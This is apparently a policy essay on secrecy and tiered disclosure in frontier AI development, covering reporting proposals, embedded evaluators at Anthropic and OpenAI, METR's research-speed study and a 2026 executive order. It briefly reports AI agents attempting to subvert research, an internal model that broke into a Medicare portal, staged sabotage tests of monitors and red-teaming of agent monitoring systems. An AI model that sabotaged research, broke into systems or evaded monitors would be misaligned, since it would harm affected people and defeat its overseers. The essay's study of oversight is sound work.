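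Kantrowitz mainly argues that secrecy makes it harder to correct "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. People can fix ordinary errors without embarrassing anyone important. In open science, critics can also attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Inside a secret project, a critic has to win a political fight against superiors and can't easily call on outside experts. Kantrowitz thinks this does most damage to ambitious projects, which need more trial and error than small improvements do.

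Kantrowitz also argues that secrecy encourages corruption. Insiders can use it to hide waste, incompetence or crime, and when colleagues see that this works and goes unpunished, they copy it. This takes time, so a new organisation full of people with good habits can work well in secret for a while. He explains the successes of the Second World War this way.

The cases give him some support. Secrecy protected the NSA's denial about the encryption standard for decades, and the Manhattan Project's overconfident history of its own security looks like an error its officials had reason to hold on to. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review similarly concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security, as the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts.

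Kantrowitz took his example from cryptography. The NSA had objected that a handful of academics might reveal weaknesses to foreign governments. The objection implied that those governments' secret agencies wouldn't find the weaknesses on their own, and Kantrowitz asked why America's secret agencies should be any better. He proposed cheap, unclassified research programmes that would run separately from the secret ones and have no access to their results.

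Eight years later, GCHQ announced that researchers working in secret had found public-key cryptography first, which weakened the example. But the outsiders did notice, when the NSA had not, that businesses would soon need strong encryption for their computers. Inman learned this only by visiting academics and companies in California.

#### Objections

Kantrowitz offers little evidence for his broadest claims. He points out that technology advanced fastest in the relatively open societies of the Industrial Revolution, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He also admits that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they build their careers on publishing.

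It isn't clear that secret organisations decay as he predicts. The NSA has worked in secret for decades without an obvious collapse in technical skill. By 1974 the designers of the Data Encryption Standard had discovered a powerful form of attack and built the standard to resist it. They kept the attack secret at the NSA's request, and academics didn't publish it until about 1990. In this case secrecy hid a good technical decision, though the standard's shortened key was a bad one for its users.

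Private companies also develop many successful products in secret. Kantrowitz partly allows for this, because he treats the market as an alternative to public scrutiny. Customers will leave an AI company whose model writes bad code, but they are a poor check on risks to other people and no check on a model that only staff can use. An executive's cherished but mistaken belief that such a model is safe could therefore last for a long time.

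People who want AI to advance more slowly have reason to welcome the inefficiency Kantrowitz describes only if secrecy slows capabilities more than safety work, and Bostrom suspects it slows safety work more. Kantrowitz listed AI among the technologies whose military uses might match the impact of nuclear weapons, and thought that living with these technologies would require much more openness.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

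The US government owned the Manhattan Project's secrets and could compel private firms to help. Park and colleagues describe how the War Production Board took over the National Carbon company's output within a week to get graphite for Fermi. AI companies own their secrets, so even the president and the defence agencies may not have access to them. The companies also profit from secrecy, so they have a reason to continue it after any danger has passed, whereas Breit's physicists wanted to publish as soon as they safely could.

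A stolen AI model would be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, but the first Soviet test came more than four years later. Soviet scientists had to check the design, and the country had to mine uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had enough suitable computers. The 12 to 18 months that spies saved the Soviet Union could therefore be a poor guide to the value of stealing a model. They are a better guide to the value of stealing methods, since the thief would still have to train a model.

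Large nuclear and AI sites are both hard to hide. Albert Engel, a congressman who toured military installations looking for waste, became suspicious of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because officials refused to let him in. Today, satellites can photograph data centres, so a company or government would struggle to conceal the scale of a very large AI project from a foreign state, though it could still hide the project's purpose. Journals would reveal less than they did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on fission had stopped appearing. Frontier AI companies already publish little about their methods, so a further silence would be hard to notice.

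## Telling a government without telling the world

The plan to share the full bird flu papers with selected readers failed in 2012 partly because nobody had prepared for it. Several recent proposals for AI are attempts to prepare early. They rely on tiered disclosure, which could in principle satisfy both sides of the argument about secrecy, because the government would hear early enough to prepare and rivals would learn little that helped them catch up.

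A tiered system sets who receives the information, how much detail they get and how long they wait for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, for example, proposes making the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, the first recipient. Developers would have to send it their test results on capabilities that could serve both attack and defence. The bureau would sort the reports and pass them on, to give defenders as much time as possible before the public found out.

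The timing of a disclosure, its level of detail and its list of recipients all affect one another. Waiting makes a detail safer to publish, because rivals may have found it for themselves by then, but a late warning is less useful. Adding recipients warns more defenders but also makes a leak more likely.

### What a company would report

Charnock and colleagues sort the information about internal models into four categories, and consider what could go wrong with disclosing each.

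The capabilities category includes how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, how it scores on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses. These facts help outsiders judge how risky the model is and how fast the company is moving. If the model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. But the same facts could reveal a new training run long before release, and news that a company had moved computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators about the model's origins first and the public after a short delay. They suggest that companies publish computing figures only in summary, or keep them confidential if even a summary would intensify the race.

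Usage means the tasks that models perform and how closely people supervise them. An unnoticed error in the code that trains the next model could affect that model, so a regulator would want to know how many code changes human experts check. A full answer might show competitors how the company works, or give them an idea they hadn't had. The proposed compromise is to tell the public the general kinds of task, and to tell auditors which parts of the training process the models work on and how independently.

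Charnock and colleagues divide safety mitigations into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a weakness. Details of its safeguards could help an intruder or a misbehaving model get past them, so the company would share those details only with auditors and regulators, through secure channels.

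Governance covers the company's own rules, such as who may use a model, what they may not use it for and how they can report a problem. Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, so outsiders can judge whether a day was long enough. But a company that has to publish its findings may examine itself less closely, and one with poor practices may defend them by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Reviewers could promise confidentiality to encourage candour.

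If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety mitigations does it apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

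Only the last question requires a number. A company could answer the other three with general assurances, so this shorter list is easier to accept but much less informative.

They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. This is close to the quarterly schedule that California law already sets for summaries of such risks. Regular reports would cover the months when the company releases no model and so has no occasion to publish a system card. Nobody has settled what counts as a significant change. One suggestion is to require a new report whenever something undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe.

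### Measuring how much research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this, and rates how sensitive each measure would be. Companies already publish some of the least sensitive, such as test scores. The table shows the four that Chan and colleagues consider most promising for confidential reports to governments.

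| Measure | Sensitivity | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run | High | How much depends on AI's judgement | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high | A growing need for oversight | Monitors may miss attempts |
| Division of computing power between activities | High | A shift towards AI agents doing research | Companies may classify the same work differently |
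| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate | Machines replacing human labour | The share also rises with chip prices |

The last measure is simple arithmetic:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 60%. If its computing bill doubles to $12 billion and its other costs stay the same, the share rises to 75%. The increase might come from AI agents doing more of the research or from a larger training run. To tell which, it would help a regulator to know how the company splits its computing power between running existing models, which agents require, and training new ones.

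Even a full set of measures could miss a sudden acceleration. In a project that used to take ten weeks, AI might now do nine weeks' work almost instantly, while people still need one week to choose the direction. Automating that last week would raise the measured share of automated work only from 90% to 100%, but it would remove the only remaining delay. Chan and colleagues warn of this kind of bottleneck, and also that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

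### The American proposal

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring major AI developers to tell the federal government whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

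ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had already explained in detail how compulsory reporting could work. The requirement would apply to a company that had begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies would meet both conditions.

The blueprint is modelled on the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and report major events between them. AI developers would file a confidential report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would be based on figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person had reviewed. The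 company's own estimates of labour saved would only supplement these.

The blueprint also includes a test for meaningful human oversight. People must be able to step in before the company uses an AI's work, and they need enough time and information to assess it. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of changes a day would presumably fail the test.

The public would get summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight material, plus a periodic government report combining data from the whole industry. A company would face penalties for knowingly lying or failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. This addresses part of companies' fear that regulators will dislike what they read, but the rest of that fear is justified, because a truthful report could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties.

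### A hypothetical case

In September 2026 two leading companies disclosed that AI was increasingly building its own next version (Barrett, 2026, *AI is now building its own successor*). In the following case, which uses invented numbers, this has gone a little further.

In a hypothetical case, a company finds one Monday that an unreleased model has doubled the speed of the company's research. Agents working alone now use 50% of its research computing, up from 20%, and human experts review 30% of changes to the training process, down from 80%. The timetable combines ARI's deadlines with the 90-day public report that Charnock and colleagues favour. The auditor's dates are invented.

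| When | Regulator receives | Auditor receives | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday of the same week | The new computing and review figures, and any safety measures the change has triggered | A request to examine the company | Nothing |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | The auditor's findings | Access to the model, staff, incident records and a sample of unreviewed changes | Nothing |
| Day 90 | A full report on each stage of research, including any attempts by AI to subvert it | The same report, to compare with its own findings | A summary of what the model is used for, how its abilities broadly differ from those of public models and how staff oversee it |
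| End of the year | Equivalent reports from the other companies | Nothing further | Combined figures for the industry |

Nobody receives the weights or a description of the training method. The auditor works inside the company and so sees more raw material than the regulator, but the company may have the right to redact what the auditor publishes.

The delays matter more than usual in this case. If research at double speed cut the doubling time for time horizons from 3.6 months to 1.8, the company's best time horizon would grow by about 5% before the regulator got its first notice and roughly triple before the public got its summary.

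The public summary is also hard to write. Mentioning the doubled speed would show every competitor that automating research works, and some may hurry to copy it. Omitting it would keep the most important fact from the public. Tiered disclosure lets a company inform the regulator without informing its rivals, but those rivals can read anything it tells the public.

### Leaks and theft

Carelessness or spies can expose government files. The xAI leak of 2025, for example, came from a US government employee. A regulator with reports from every leading developer might also be a more attractive target than any one company, because a single theft would show which developer was ahead.

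ARI proposes guarding the reports according to their sensitivity and exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would keep competitors from obtaining trade secrets through these requests, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

Keeping the most dangerous material out of the file helps more. A thief who stole the reports in the hypothetical case would learn that the company had automated much of its research, but not how. In the earlier lead-time example, secrecy delayed the rival by four months. If telling the government made an immediate leak 10 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be 0.4 months of lead. In the hospital example, early private warning prevented four months of exposure to attack. Both examples use invented numbers, and a month of lead isn't equivalent to a month of exposure, but a modest extra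 risk of a leak looks like a poor reason to tell the government nothing.

Safeguard details need more caution because a thief could use them directly. Officials could inspect the details at the company and take away only their conclusions.

Combining companies' figures offers less protection than it seems to, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a regulator publishes an average of 40% for three companies. A company whose own figure is 20% can work out that the other two average 50%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. The regulator might have to publish broad ranges instead.

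### Whether officials could use the reports

A report is little use to an official who can't interpret it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, no existing federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth to fully support the government's work on AI, though the paper credits CAISI with a base of expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a framework in which CAISI must test models before release. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests on time.

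ARI proposes dedicated funding and hiring powers, possibly including the special pay rules of a national laboratory. Permanent teams would examine each developer, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do with the largest banks. Private auditors could take on some of the work later, but ARI thinks there is no healthy market for them yet and wants the government to keep doing part of every kind of examination. The plan is more realistic than it would be for most industries because there are few companies to examine. It still depends on Congress providing the money and on skilled people choosing government jobs over higher-paid ones at the companies.

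Officials need more than expertise to know when to worry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that measures like those of Chan and colleagues don't specify what value would indicate excessive risk. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would learn from the report that experts review 30% of changes, but not whether 30% was enough. ARI would require each company to state in advance which results would make it act, and would let the regulator set minimum standards for those commitments.

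Vague reporting duties also cause trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. "Material change" could be as hard to define. Until regulators gain some experience, the fixed quarterly report may be more dependable than the four-day notice, though slower.

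### Who stays uninformed

A confidential channel could limit knowledge to the kind of small group that Kokotajlo fears. The US executive branch has already kept its own rules from the public. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

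Allied governments could also lack access to models. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Companies can't be sure who in the government will see their reports. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that the White House had recently asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently CAISI under a new name) to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A developer might be frank with technical staff but more guarded if it expected political appointees to read the same report.

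Public summaries and industry-wide reports, the usual reply, would help keep everyone else informed, especially if a law fixed their contents and dates so that an administration couldn't quietly drop them. ARI would also publish every company's safety framework, and its scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But nine years is a long time in AI, and Congress could spend most of it relying on combined figures. A stronger version would also give selected committees the confidential reports. Committee members would need the power to ask questions and call on expert advice, because the few members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project's bomb in 1944 did little more than approve its budget.

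### Who decides what to measure

A company controls most of the evidence about its own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. A company could pick flattering measures or, fearing government intervention, understate how much research it had automated.

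Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written report leaves a record that regulators can use if the report later proves false. This may deter outright lies, but it is less effective against a company that avoids looking for problems, since the company can truthfully report that it found none. A report that OpenAI filed the day after the Medicare breach, for instance, could have been honest and still left the breach out.

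Regulators can reduce this problem by setting the measures themselves and asking how hard the company looked for misbehavior. One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's monitors catch. If the monitors catch half of the staged attempts and have flagged ten real ones, the true number may be nearer 20. This correction is rough, because an AI trying to hide could be harder to catch than one following instructions to misbehave. But it would stop a company with poor monitoring from looking safer than one with good monitoring.

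Someone also has to check what companies tell the government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by California's governor, describes its approach as "trust but verify". It recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, so that regulators don't depend only on what companies say about themselves. Under ARI's blueprint, a whistleblower's report could trigger an immediate examination, which would give a company some reason to expect a misleading figure to be discovered.

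## Rules that companies set for themselves

Frontier developers published safety policies and test results before any law required them to. Laws in California and Europe now cover some of these documents, but companies still decide most of what goes into them and how far to go beyond the legal minimum.

### What companies publish, and who can change it

A safety policy is a company's promise about how it will handle more capable models. It usually sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take once a model crosses one. By February 2025, METR had listed policies from eight companies. The company that sets the thresholds normally also judges whether its models have crossed them.

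A system card accompanies a model's release. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute, but the company sets the timetable. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, for strategic deception and sabotage.

A risk report sets out a company's argument about how dangerous its models are, including models it uses internally. Anthropic has published several since 2025, and it writes a public version and a fuller private one for reviewers. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. An outside evaluator under contract with a company can see more than the public does and publish some of it.

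| Means | What outsiders learn | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | What the company promises to do, and when | It can rewrite the promise |
| System card | How a model did in tests before release | It can say less in the next one |
| Risk report | Why the company thinks the risk is acceptable | It can revise the argument and cut the public version |
| Incident report | What went wrong | It chooses the date, unless a law sets one |
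| Evaluator contract | What an outsider with inside access concludes | It can refuse requests, redact evidence or decline to renew |

A company that withdraws from voluntary disclosure mostly does so by not producing its next document, since it can't take back what people have already read. The withdrawal is easy to miss because no one announces that a report won't appear.

Outside criticism can still change these documents. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected the company to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one so readers could compare them. The correction depended on Anthropic inviting the review and being willing to act on it.

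### How much they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

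The drop overstates the decline in openness, because the researchers made the questions harder and assessed a different set of companies. The index also rewards disclosure of any kind. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM has fewer secrets about frontier AI to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Few people have checked whether companies keep their promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was about 50%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. A government relying on voluntary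 promises would also struggle to tell that company from a careless one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic, Mythos had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

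Anthropic was fairly open about what the model could do. It published a long system card and technical accounts of several flaws that the software's owners had already repaired. It withheld details of the rest, more than 99% of the total, because attackers could still have used them. For some of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the document hasn't changed. Anthropic could therefore prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers find the flaws.

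Anthropic itself chose who got access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

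Choosing large software makers makes sense for defence. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the update also protects hospitals without access to Mythos. Organisations that rely on old or custom-built software benefit much less, because no launch partner will repair that software. The programme was not simply a way of keeping rivals out, since Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, could use the model while many smaller firms had to wait.

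Anthropic was vaguer about its contact with governments. It mentioned continuing discussions with American officials about the model's uses in attack and defence, but did not say when they began. Some officials evidently knew before the public did, but it is not clear from the announcement whether they had days or months of warning. In the earlier hospital example, where repairs took four months, that difference would have decided whether the warning was useful.

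Mythos is good evidence that a company can reveal a dangerous capability while restricting access to it. Anthropic gave defenders a head start without publishing weights, methods or usable attacks, which supporters of secrecy can cite in their favor. But the restriction covered only one company's model. Another developer with a similar model could have sold it to everyone the same week, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on hacking. The head start was therefore likely to last months, and no public authority had to approve how Anthropic used it.

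### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't examine a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

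In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

#### Anthropic's terms

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now have access comparable to an employee's at Anthropic, under an arrangement the company announced on 15 October. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it has a narrow right to remove certain material before publication.

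Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't simply publish the material because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. So it wants evaluators to see the evidence and share "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

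#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular job.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and the strength of its monitors | Its findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
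| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Results for released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's six-person team, which has four months to evaluate OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that staff often switched off a monitor, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the monitor's records, to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could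 report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot, starting in early December, by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can read the raw written reasoning of OpenAI's models and many records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, and will publish a list of their requests that shows which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

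The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report. The committee oversees OpenAI but is part of OpenAI's own structure, so reporting to it doesn't inform any government.

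#### A year earlier

OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved since November 2025, when it published extracts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, and classed unreleased models, their outputs and the contract terms as confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now explain their terms and say when a redaction has affected their conclusions. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is left over from the older approach.

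Apollo has already used its freedom to discuss the limits on its access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. A public complaint gives OpenAI a reason to widen the access, but Apollo can't compel it to.

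Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots and thinks the company chose credible partners, but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce likewise says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's pilots because it is broader and doesn't confine METR to published models.

#### Whether an invited evaluator is a check

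Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the accounting profession's rules would probably disqualify an accountant with comparable ties from an audit.

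The objection about authority is the most convincing. A bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions, because their power comes from law. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could let the arrangement lapse, although doing so after a critical report would attract attention.

The evidence for bias is weaker. METR criticised both Anthropic's February and August risk reports. It takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, and raised about $71 million in commitments from funders in the six months to August. Social ties could still affect which questions METR asks, or how charitably it reads an ambiguous answer. A second evaluator with different ties would help detect this.

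Inside access is useful even without legal authority. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An earlier exercise at Anthropic had similar results.

Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation with material from both Anthropic and OpenAI is an obvious target, and its security budget is presumably much smaller than theirs.

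### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research is the best test so far of what an invited evaluator can tell the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. Its staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

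METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed applies only to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that measures models' general ability. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

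METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If a company is moving at twice its former speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then

speed without AI's contribution = 2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times the former speed.

This calculation is rough, and METR considered the 80% figure very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

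Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included. Secrecy about capabilities had therefore hidden a change in the speed of AI development as well as individual models, and a government forecasting from public releases could have missed that change.

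#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but it chose to use that right narrowly.

METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers learned that METR had found no clear bottleneck, but they couldn't check how well it had looked.

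Earlier redactions were lighter. In its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property, and thought the labels appropriate. It judged each redaction by its scope, its justification, whether it balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any disagreement between METR and the company. For its study of four companies in early 2026, METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond any noted in the text. The comparison suggests that companies will hide more as evaluators ask about the research process, which is where governments know least. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive, because these were different kinds of study.

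#### The August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had already said that AI had sped up the company's work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

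METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A public statement that the speed-up was below 2 would have given officials little reason to suspect that.

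Anthropic's statement was consistent with its best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out the company's doubt. The need to protect methods can't easily explain the omission, because the words "it seems plausible" wouldn't reveal any technique to a competitor.

#### What each side can take from it

People who favour secrecy can reasonably claim that the November arrangement worked. The public learned the main conclusion a week after METR finished its work. Competitors didn't get the underlying data, some of which might have helped them, such as how Anthropic divided its computing power. Governments also got a warning from an organisation with no product to sell.

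Even with the redactions, though, the published conclusion may encourage competitors to automate their research, as in the hypothetical case of doubled research speed. The redactions can only limit how much competitors learn about how to do it.

Critics of secrecy have stronger evidence in the August report. Outsiders learned that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public only because an evaluator had read both versions. METR also remarked that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. This supports the critics' case because ambiguous evidence benefits most from more readers, and very few people had read this evidence.

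Those readers needn't include rival companies. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Giving the unredacted version to a regulator or committee in confidence would largely meet Anthropic's stated concern, if the recipient could keep it secure. Anthropic can currently decide whether to offer it.

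## Rules set by the US executive branch

The main federal policy on frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It deals almost entirely with hacking and is voluntary, so it would not oblige Anthropic to show METR's full report to anyone. Officials have had more influence over new models than the order suggests, mostly through private letters and requests.

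### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to choose the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning exactly why.

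Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, it can give the government access, with protections for its trade secrets, for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate.

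The period lasts at most thirty days and ends when the partners get the model. In the earlier hospital example, a company released a model in month 6 and hospitals needed four months to strengthen their systems. Suppose the government got the model in month 4 and the partners got it in month 5. Hospitals that started work as soon as the government had the model would finish in month 8, after two months of exposure instead of four. If confidentiality rules stopped officials from warning hospitals until the partners had the model, the hospitals would finish in month 9.

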